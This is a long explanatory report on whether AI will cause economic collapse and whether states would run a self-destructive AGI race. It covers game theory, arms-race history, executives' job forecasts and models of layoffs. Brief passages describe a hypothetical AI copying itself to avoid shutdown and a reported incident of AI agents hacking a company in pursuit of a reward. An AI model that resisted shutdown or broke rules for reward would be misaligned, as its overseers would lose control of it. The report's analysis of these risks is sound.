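# AI, economic collapse and a self-destructive arms race: the claims, and whether rival nations would run such a race

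## The two claims and the ideas needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or planning. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. OpenAI's o1, the company's first "reasoning" model, was a frontier model when it came out in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed that it had mastered the same approach (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). By 2026, the frontier models were newer systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

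As these models improved, two warnings became common. One is that AI will destroy the economy, and the other is that competition over AI will become a race that destroys those who take part. Some of these warnings came from the heads of the companies that build the models.

### The two claims

The economic claim is that AI will take over so much paid work, so quickly, that mass unemployment follows and the economy breaks down. Economists call the loss of jobs or paid tasks to AI displacement. Several AI executives have forecast a great deal of it, but displacement alone does not imply collapse, because an economy can lose many jobs and still produce more than before. Many AI researchers expect AI to speed up growth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least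 even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. (Sceptics reply that even the best ideas must pass through procurement and production, which are slow.) Anyone who predicts economic collapse from lost jobs must also explain why the machines' output would not reach the people they replaced.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, makes the claim about the race most bluntly. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI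 Manhattan Project* that "an AGI race is a suicide race."

His argument depends on what might come after AGI. Superintelligence (some papers write ASI) is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would do better research than the best chemists, plan better than the best generals and argue better than the best lawyers. Nobody has built one, and Rendall and colleagues call it a theoretical possibility for now. They also take seriously the idea that AI could do AI research and produce better AI researchers, which would then do the same, so that the step from AGI to superintelligence could take very little time.

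Tegmark fears loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. If engineers gave a system a target and then decided to switch it off, a sufficiently capable system might copy itself to computers elsewhere first, because it could not reach the target once it was off. It would not need malice or consciousness to do this. Present systems already act against their developers' intentions, which is the milder part of the definition. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The claim that people will be unable to stop such systems is still a prediction.

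Tegmark called an uncontrollable intelligence the "almost inevitable" result of a race and wrote that the leading experts agree there is no way to control one. He overstates the agreement. In the 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which is alarming, but a majority thought it less likely than that. The more modest claim that a race carries a serious risk of ruin for everyone in it is much easier to defend, and it is enough to make racing look strange.

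The economic claim and the claim about the race could each be true without the other. AI could wreck the labour market even if no government hurried, and a race could end in war while unemployment was still low. Speed contributes to both dangers, because the faster companies and governments deploy the technology, the less time workers have to find other jobs and engineers have to test what they built.

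### Why race for a prize that ruins the winner?

Tegmark thinks no country should want to be first to build AGI if AGI would ruin whichever country built it. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quoted him as saying that no government, China's included, has an incentive to build AGI "that takes away all their power".

Katzke and Futerman (2024) worked the puzzle out in more detail in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. But an AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed superpower could also overpower the state that built it, if control failed. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities advanced very fast, because other states would keep up with gradual progress, and control is hardest when the advance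 is very fast. On their argument, any AI powerful enough to be worth a desperate race would also be powerful enough to threaten the state that built it.

A state may join a self-destructive arms race because it does not believe in the danger, or because it fears its rival more than the danger.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to race for it, as Katzke and Futerman point out. Disbelief would produce a race only if leaders believed that the power was real and that they could control it. Tegmark had this attitude in mind when he called the contest a "hopium war". Leaders need not be stupid to think this way. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, and the experts disagree, so a government could honestly conclude that its own engineers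 will keep control.

A state that fears its rival can accept everything Tegmark says and still race. Its leaders reason that the other side will build the AI anyway, and that living under a rival's AI would be worse than taking the risk themselves. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. American officials have talked about AI similarly. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI pursues and what people want from it. Hegseth was speaking of AI in existing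 military systems, so his remark shows the same reasoning applied where the stakes are lower than with superintelligence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each side, afraid that the other will dominate, removes the safeguards that might slow it down.

The answer matters because the remedies differ. Better evidence of the danger could stop a state that races because it doesn't believe the danger is real, but would do little to stop one that races because it fears its rival. That state needs some assurance about what its rival is doing.

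### What a game is

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, has terms for this kind of reasoning. A game in this sense is any situation in which each person's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own.

Anna and Ben own bakeries opposite each other, and each must decide whether to open on Sundays. If both close, customers buy their bread on Saturday and both bakers get a day off. If only one opens, that baker takes much of the other's trade. If both open, they split the same customers and neither gets a day off. A player's payoff is how good or bad a result is for them, counting everything they care about, which here means money and time off. Suppose each baker ranks the results, from best to worst, as opening alone, both closing, both opening, and closing alone.

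A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. Anna's best reply is to open whatever Ben does, since she wins his customers if he closes and avoids losing hers if he opens. Opening is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is the best reply to anything the other player does. The same holds for Ben, so both open. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both bakers would still prefer that they both close.

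The game changes if both bakers have small children and value a free Sunday more than the other's customers. Each now likes it best when both close, though closing alone is still the worst result. Anna does best to close if the other shop closes and to open if it opens, so she no longer has a dominant strategy. There are two Nash equilibria, both closed and both open, and which one occurs depends on what each baker expects of the other. Both can end up opening even though they would both prefer a free Sunday, because neither trusts the other to close.

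In the simple models of an AI race, the players are states, and each can either race (develop at full speed) or pause (hold back for safety). Much of the theoretical argument is about which version of the bakers' street matches their situation. The first version is the well-known prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say the states are in the second, which they call a trust dilemma. In either version, players act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a government that wrongly believes its AI is safe will act as if it were in a different game from the real one.

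### Three competitions under one name

People use the word "race" for at least three competitions over AI, and they often slide from one to another.

Companies compete for customers and investors. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in February 2026 that he believes the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the chief executive (reported in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). A government could solve this problem by binding all the firms under its law at once.

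This report is mainly about the competition between states for general leadership in AI, which covers economic weight, influence over technical standards, scientific strength and, at the extreme, superintelligence. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race" and made global dominance its goal. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) contrasts this competition with financial markets, where regulators automatically halt trading if prices move too fast. States have no such regulator, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves.

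Armed forces compete over AI weapons and related military systems, including drones, targeting and command. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the pressure by asking how the United States should respond if an opponent's machines make decisions faster than American humans can, even if those decisions are bad. This competition could make wars faster and harder to stop, even without superintelligence.

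The three competitions do reinforce one another. Arbel and Tokson describe technology lobbyists who cite the race with China as a reason to leave American companies unregulated. But evidence about one competition is weak evidence about another. Bove measures the "arms race" by the capital going into it, which analysts expected to exceed $600 billion in the United States alone in 2026. Most of that is commercial investment in data centres. It shows that firms are in a hurry, but not whether either government would knowingly gamble on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted at the end of 2024 that the usual aim in Washington was a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

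### Arms races and security dilemmas

An arms race, in the broad sense, is a competition in which states build up capabilities in response to one another. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some scholars define the term more strictly. Michael Wallace, writing in 1979, counted a competition as an arms race only if rivalry caused the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time. He put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25.

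*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* concluded that there was no AI arms race by Wallace's test. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, but the article's other objection is less dated. It argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most of the private money in it does not buy weapons. Arbel and Tokson add that this competition lacks a race's finish line because each advance leaks to the other side, as the four months between o1 and R1 suggest. They allow one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so fast that its owner's lead keeps growing, though they doubt that progress would work that way. The case for a race to superintelligence depends largely on that exception.

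The article prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped to push Germany into developing its own. Both armies then faced a horrible new weapon, and neither gained much from it. Making a rival less secure is sometimes useful because it may deter an attack, and the trouble comes from how the rival responds. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. Arbel and Tokson think even talk can start the process, because if one government announces a race and spends accordingly, the other sees a threat and spends too, and each then takes the other's spending as proof that the race was real.

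### The phrase since 2017

The phrase "AI arms race" was in use shortly before Vladimir Putin made the idea famous. In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons which warned that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea", as *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, records. On 1 September 2017, at the start of the school year, Putin told Russian pupils that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Later writers have usually left out the rest of what he said. Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) notes that he also called a monopoly on AI undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said that there might be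 an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. In December 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019). The commission's proposal of 2024 described the pursuit of AGI itself as a race, and the Action Plan of 2025 made winning the race official policy. In 2026 Donald Trump had his own version of Putin's sentence, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and newspapers applied "arms race" to both companies and countries, often quoting Putin.

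## What AI executives have said about jobs and the economy

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on an interview he gave in May of that year, reported his view that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. Journalists have repeated that sentence ever since, but it is Axios' paraphrase. In a passage that Axios did quote, Amodei imagined a future in which doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job, and he was worried about who would share in such a boom.

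Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. He said this would eventually reduce the need for people to do that work.

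Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was less gloomy in 2025 than later reports made him sound. He said on a podcast that year that a lot of jobs would go away, but that people had always found new things to do and he did not believe they would ever run out of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* quotes a blunter remark, that entire job categories would be "totally, totally gone".

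### Amodei's reasoning

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei repeated that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years of his 2025 warning. He agreed that it was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some readers had missed the time range. He allowed up to five years because companies might adopt AI slowly, though he suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist well before then. He also thought the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.

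Amodei compared AI with farm machinery. At first machines did part of a farmer's job, and farmers earned more because each could do far more of the rest. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and farm workers moved into factories. Amodei said AI might follow the same course, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it" because AI is improving faster than farm machinery did and would also be good at the new jobs that displaced people would turn to. He feared that people of lower intellectual ability, who cannot easily retrain, could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

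Near the start of the essay he wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with a strong bet. The bet is more informative because it shows which way he leans.

### How the tone changed during 2026

Altman shifted first. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he spoke of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He still expected AI to displace more workers. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026) reports that he went further on 26 May, speaking by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia summit in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted" to have been "pretty wrong" about its economic impact. He was admitting only his own mistake, not the industry's, and he added that the risk might still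 materialise.

Altman changed his mind partly because he tried letting AI answer his messages and emails. He went back to answering them himself because he found that people care about dealing with other people. This is an odd basis for a view of the labour market, because a chief executive's correspondence is much more personal than a junior analyst's spreadsheets.

Reporters also thought Amodei was retreating. In early May he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Rogelberg presents this as a reversal, but Amodei made the same point about farm machinery in his January essay, with the same percentages, and described it as the stage before machines do everything. Someone who believes that account can say that AI is making workers more valuable now and still expect it to replace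 them later.

Amodei's next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, supports that reading. He wrote that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss whatever anyone did to prevent it. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he warned people so that they could prepare. His proposals included wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he thought governments would probably need to support many people's incomes for the long term, perhaps through a universal basic income. His co-founder Chris Olah had given a similar warning in the week of Altman's admission, telling a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI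 and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, appeared to contradict them in July, when he wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far and did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Amodei had already agreed that the losses had probably not begun, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treats McCrory's view as a rebuttal. McCrory and Amodei do seem to differ over the gaps in what AI can do. McCrory points out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's classification, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. Amodei expects developers to close such gaps quickly, often within months, by training the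 next model on whatever the last one did badly. If he is right, an occupation's remaining human tasks will protect its workers only briefly.

Altman became even more optimistic. In July he said he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Down To Earth says Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos also present AI as a source of long-term job growth, and complains that neither explained how this would happen. Zuckerberg's 2025 remark about needing fewer people to write code is compatible with that view if the engineers find other work.

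### Forecasts and conditional warnings

Most of the executives' statements are conditional warnings or have no deadline, so events can hardly refute them. In a conditional warning, the speaker claims only that something could happen, or that it will happen if something else happens first, whereas a forecast is a claim that it will happen, ideally by a given date.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Time limit | What would count against it | Source |
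|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI will probably code like a mid-level engineer, and companies will eventually need fewer people for this work | End of 2025 for the AI, none for the jobs | AI that still coded worse than that in 2026 | Axios |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years, so May 2030 at the latest | Unemployment that stays under 10%, if "could" means "will" | Axios |
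| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, by May 2026 | AI will be able to automate most white-collar work | 18 months, so November 2027 at the latest | AI that still cannot do most of this work, whatever happens to jobs | Rogelberg |
| Altman, May 2026 | A "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely | None | Mass job losses, though "unlikely" allows for them | Axios |
| Amodei, June 2026 | There is a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss | None | No particular outcome | Amodei |
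| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher | One year, so July 2027 | A clear rise that economists can trace to AI | Lichtenberg |

McCrory took the biggest risk, because his claim is definite and its date is close. His forecast and Amodei's can both come true, but if unemployment is still low in July 2027, the rise Amodei warned of would have to happen in less than three years. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is harder to check, because someone would first have to decide which jobs count as entry-level.

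### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement coordinated by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They said that AI could become "radically more powerful" over the next decade, and that this could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit, and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building incentives, guardrails and institutions.

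The signatories included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, as well as Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. Acemoglu's signature is surprising because people who play down the danger also cite him. Rogelberg uses a 2018 study of Acemoglu's to support the optimism of David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs. The study found that higher productivity usually creates enough demand for labour to offset what AI displaces.

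The wording helps explain how such a varied group could agree. The Decoder points out that the statement uses "may" or "could" throughout when describing AI's effects, and gives no specific policies or dates. Someone who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely can still sign it if they think it likely enough to prepare for. Friar could sign within days of Altman's cheerful remark without contradicting him, because Altman was talking about the past. One supporter, Tom Cunningham of the AI research organisation METR, said "We are driving in fog". The statement is good evidence that prominent economists take the possibility of such effects seriously, but not that they expect the losses Amodei described.

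### What other chief executives expect

AI companies can only guess how their customers will use the technology, so it helps to know what those customers plan. A survey by EY-Parthenon, part of the accounting and consulting firm EY, seems to show a sharp drop in the share of chief executives who expect large job cuts. The usual summary is that it fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026.

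Those two figures measure different expectations, and neither is about large cuts. EY (2026) reported in January that the share of chief executives who believed AI investment would reduce headcount had fallen from 46 percent in January 2025 to 24 percent in December 2025. The 20 percent figure is the share of 1,200 chief executives surveyed in March and April 2026 who expected AI to reduce hiring. EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) says this was "down from 46% in 2024", which looks like the earlier headcount figure with a different date. A company can hire fewer people without shrinking if few of its staff leave.

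The questionnaire also lowered the later figure. EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) asked how AI would change workforce strategy over the next three years and allowed respondents at most two answers. The options included "reducing hiring in certain roles", retraining staff and redesigning jobs, so an executive who planned to do all three had to leave one out. The fall from 46 to 24 percent is therefore the better evidence, and it is still a large change in less than a year.

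Other surveys had mixed results. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) covers a poll by the consultancy KPMG in which 9 percent of chief executives of large American companies planned to cut their workforce in 2026 because of AI, while 55 percent expected AI to increase their hiring. But Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* found that the share of chief executives reducing junior roles had doubled since 2025. The finding on junior roles is more relevant to Amodei's forecast, which was about beginners, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without shrinking its total workforce.

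### Who said that AI would destroy the economy?

Hardly any AI executives have predicted economic collapse. The statements that come closest describe workers losing their income while the economy grows. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes three economic scenarios that Anthropic published two months before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the most extreme, AI does the vast majority of knowledge work better than people do, and nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job by 2030. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but output grows by 15 percent a year, which would be unprecedented.

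The bleakest recent prediction came from an employee rather than an executive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* reports that Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview on 15 November 2026 that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable", which he thought very likely. Lin expected AI to match or exceed top experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027, though permanent unemployment might take longer. He was giving his own opinion, which goes well beyond the company's scenarios.

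Journalists have made the executives sound more extreme than they were. Axios supplied the word "bloodbath" for Amodei's forecast, as well as the claim that AI could wipe out "tens of millions of jobs" in a very short time. Others dropped "entry-level", which turned a forecast about beginners into one about all office workers. Rogelberg did this in May 2026, and the headline of Ishtiaque (2026), *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, omitted the word in November. News outlets have also reported old warnings as new. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* appeared on 25 November 2026, but its source was a television interview of 16 November 2025. Counting the five years from the article instead of the interview puts Amodei's deadline about a year too late.

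### Huang's objection, and who gains from each view

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. According to Down To Earth, he described chief executives who fear that AI will cause major layoffs as lazy and irresponsible. This has some force as a criticism of managers. If AI makes a team twice as productive, its manager can dismiss half the team or find twice as much work for it, and dismissing people takes less imagination. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei draws much the same distinction between using AI to cut costs and using it to do more with the same staff. He hopes to steer customers towards the second but expects the market to produce both. Huang's criticism is weaker against the long-term worry that AI could do the extra work too, because a manager would then gain nothing by keeping the team.

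Huang has an obvious interest in reassuring people, since public hostility to AI could reduce demand for his chips. Warnings can also be good for business, because an executive who says his product could do half of all junior office work is advertising it to employers. Amodei knows that critics accuse him of hype, and Axios noted that he gave his 2025 interview after spending the day on stage promoting Claude. But he has also called for taxes that his own company would pay. He suggested that the government take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue each time someone uses an AI model, which he admitted was "not in my economic interest".

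Down To Earth considers it "obvious" that the approaching share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic led their heads to soften their predictions. The timing fits Altman reasonably well but Amodei badly, because he renewed his warning in June and his company published its scenarios in the last months before its own sale. Investors had reason to welcome the prospect of AI doing people's work. Truthdig reports that Anthropic's filing for the sale implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, which the company derived largely from the earnings of the world's knowledge workers. Truthdig concludes that the company's profits depend on displacing an enormous share of them. That goes a little too far, since Anthropic could also earn money by making those workers more productive. But a company that bases its market estimate on wages has a motive to promise investors large savings on labour, and also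 to reassure voters, who might otherwise demand restrictions.

Employers also have an interest in attributing layoffs to AI, because it makes them sound more modern than admitting to weak sales or careless hiring would. Altman's remark about "AI washing" suits OpenAI, which would rather not be blamed for layoffs, but the practice he described would make AI look more destructive than it is.

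## How AI could damage an economy, and what the data show

AI could damage an economy by taking over people's work faster than they find other work, or by earning too little to repay what companies have spent building it. Mass displacement requires AI that works very well, while a financial crash becomes more likely if AI sells worse than investors expect. Both could still happen at once if AI did a great deal of human work but competition between its makers kept prices so low that investors lost money.

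### From lost wages to further layoffs

Suppose an insurance company replaces 100 claims clerks with AI. The clerks lose their wages and spend less on restaurants and cars. Restaurants and car dealers then lay off some of their own staff, who also cut their spending. If every 100 layoffs caused 30 more, those 30 would cause another 9, and the total would approach 143. Each round would be smaller than the last, so the layoffs would eventually stop. They would continue without end only if each lost job destroyed at least one other job, which is unlikely for several reasons.

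One is that the insurer's saving still goes to someone. If competition forces the company to cut its prices, its customers have more to spend elsewhere. If it keeps the saving as profit, the owners can spend or invest it, or the government can tax it and pay the clerks an income. Owners are usually richer than clerks and spend a smaller share of each extra dollar, so some demand disappears unless the money goes into new investment.

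The clerks may also find work of a kind that nobody did before. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also report that as computers spread between 1978 and 1998, firms that had existed before 1978 lost a net 5.7 million jobs, while firms that started later gained 43 million. Not all of those gains were due to computers, because new firms replace old ones in any period. In the industries most exposed to automation, the old firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982, when any extra hiring by new firms was still too small to measure reliably. An economy can therefore go years with visible losses and no visible gains. Amodei worries that AI will do the new jobs too, and the history of machines that could not do them is weak evidence against him.

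Slow adoption gives people and firms time to adjust. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI only if the total cost of computing and of human review and correction is lower than the cost of having a person do it. Paid working hours fell by 4.6 percent when they simulated an improvement in AI that arrived all at once. When the same improvement was spread over seven years, hours fell by only a quarter of a percent and recovered after about seven years, because existing firms had time to expand and new products had time to reach customers. The model assumes that people review the AI's work, so it is a poor guide to AI that needs no review.

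Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think human checking will be the main limit on how much useful work AI does, because AI's output can grow much faster than the hours people have to check it. They doubt this limit will hold, because competition will tempt firms to use unchecked output, and firms that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experts to do the checking later.

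### Jobs lost and jobs found

Whether AI causes mass unemployment depends on how long people stay out of work as well as on how many lose their jobs.

In November 2026 the American labour force was 170.5 million people, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). About 1.9 million of the unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks, as ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports. So roughly 1.9 million people become unemployed each month, and since the total is not growing, about as many stop being unemployed. Dividing 6.9 by 1.9 gives an average spell of about 3.6 months. (Some of those who leave unemployment have given up looking, so finding a job probably takes longer than this.)

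If AI displaces additional workers every year, the number of extra unemployed people eventually settles at the number displaced per year multiplied by the average number of years they take to find work. For example, if AI displaced 3 million people a year and each took one year to find work, there would be 3 million extra unemployed people. Total unemployment would then be 9.9 million in a labor force of 170.5 million, or 5.8 percent.

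| Workers displaced by AI each year | Unemployment if they need 3.6 months | If they need 1 year | If they need 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 3 million | 4.6% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 10 million | 5.8% | 9.9% | 21.6% |

If ten million workers a year were displaced and found jobs as quickly as people do now, unemployment would rise no more than if one million a year were displaced and each took three years to find work. If displaced workers never found jobs, unemployment would keep rising. With three million displaced a year, it would pass 10 percent in about three and a half years.

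These figures exclude further layoffs caused by lower spending. They are calculated as if the number of layoffs and the length of the job search were independent, which is optimistic. A claims clerk whose employer closes can normally apply to another insurer. If AI takes over claims work at every insurer at once, the clerk has to change occupation, so AI both increases layoffs and lengthens the search for a new job.

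### Why competing firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition prevents managers from holding back on layoffs, even if they can all see that the layoffs will destroy the spending their firms depend on.

In a hypothetical industry of ten similar firms, a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $60 if AI does it, so automating it saves $40. The displaced worker then spends $50 less on the industry's products, which costs each firm $5 in sales. The firm that automates is $35 better off, while its nine rivals bear $45 of the $50 loss. But if all ten automate one such task, each saves $40 and loses $50 in sales, so each ends up $10 worse off than if none had automated. A firm that refused while the other nine automated would do even worse, losing $45 in sales and saving nothing. Automating is therefore a dominant strategy, and the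 firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the bakers who both open on Sundays.

In the model, *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses per task, and *N* is the number of firms. A firm automates if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, but the firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. The lost spending is *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and *η* is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits.

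The fuller version assumes that each further task is harder to automate than the last, with a constant *k* setting how quickly the difficulty rises. Each firm then automates a share of its tasks equal to (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, while the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms, AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the industry and displaced workers who recover 30 percent of their pay. With *w* and *k* set to 1, the firms automate 65 percent of their tasks, when 35 percent would maximise their joint profit. Workers' income falls by about 46 percent, compared with about 25 percent if the firms cooperated. The inputs are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that workers would still lose income if firms cooperated, because cooperation would prevent only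 the automation that also harms owners.

More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. A monopolist would not over-automate. Promises between firms do not help, since each would gain by breaking its own. A universal basic income supports living standards, but in the model it does not change firms' choice because it raises each firm's revenue by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, fully corrects the incentive. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be $45, and automating would no longer be profitable.

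The result depends heavily on what happens to the displaced workers. If they moved to better-paid jobs, *η* would exceed 1, spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry and that AI does not increase output. They report that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions, though less spending is lost when owners spend some of their profits in the industry.

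Nobody has measured this effect in real industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to do the same within a year. But the economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are also hiring the most, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). This does not show that AI causes hiring, since growing companies buy more of everything.

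### How an AI boom could end in a recession

The financial danger begins with the money going into data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Spending on American data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). The chips and other equipment inside the buildings cost far more. Analysts expected total American investment in AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026, Bove reported. That is about 2 percent of the country's annual output.

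Companies make these investments years before they know what customers will pay. Those that borrow are especially exposed, because they owe interest even if the customers don't come. If revenue disappointed, the companies' share prices would fall, lenders would refuse new loans, and the companies would cancel unfinished projects. Builders and chip factories would then lose orders and lay off staff. Shareholders who felt poorer would spend less, and banks and funds that had lost money on AI loans might lend less to companies unrelated to AI. This could cause a recession even if AI had not replaced any workers.

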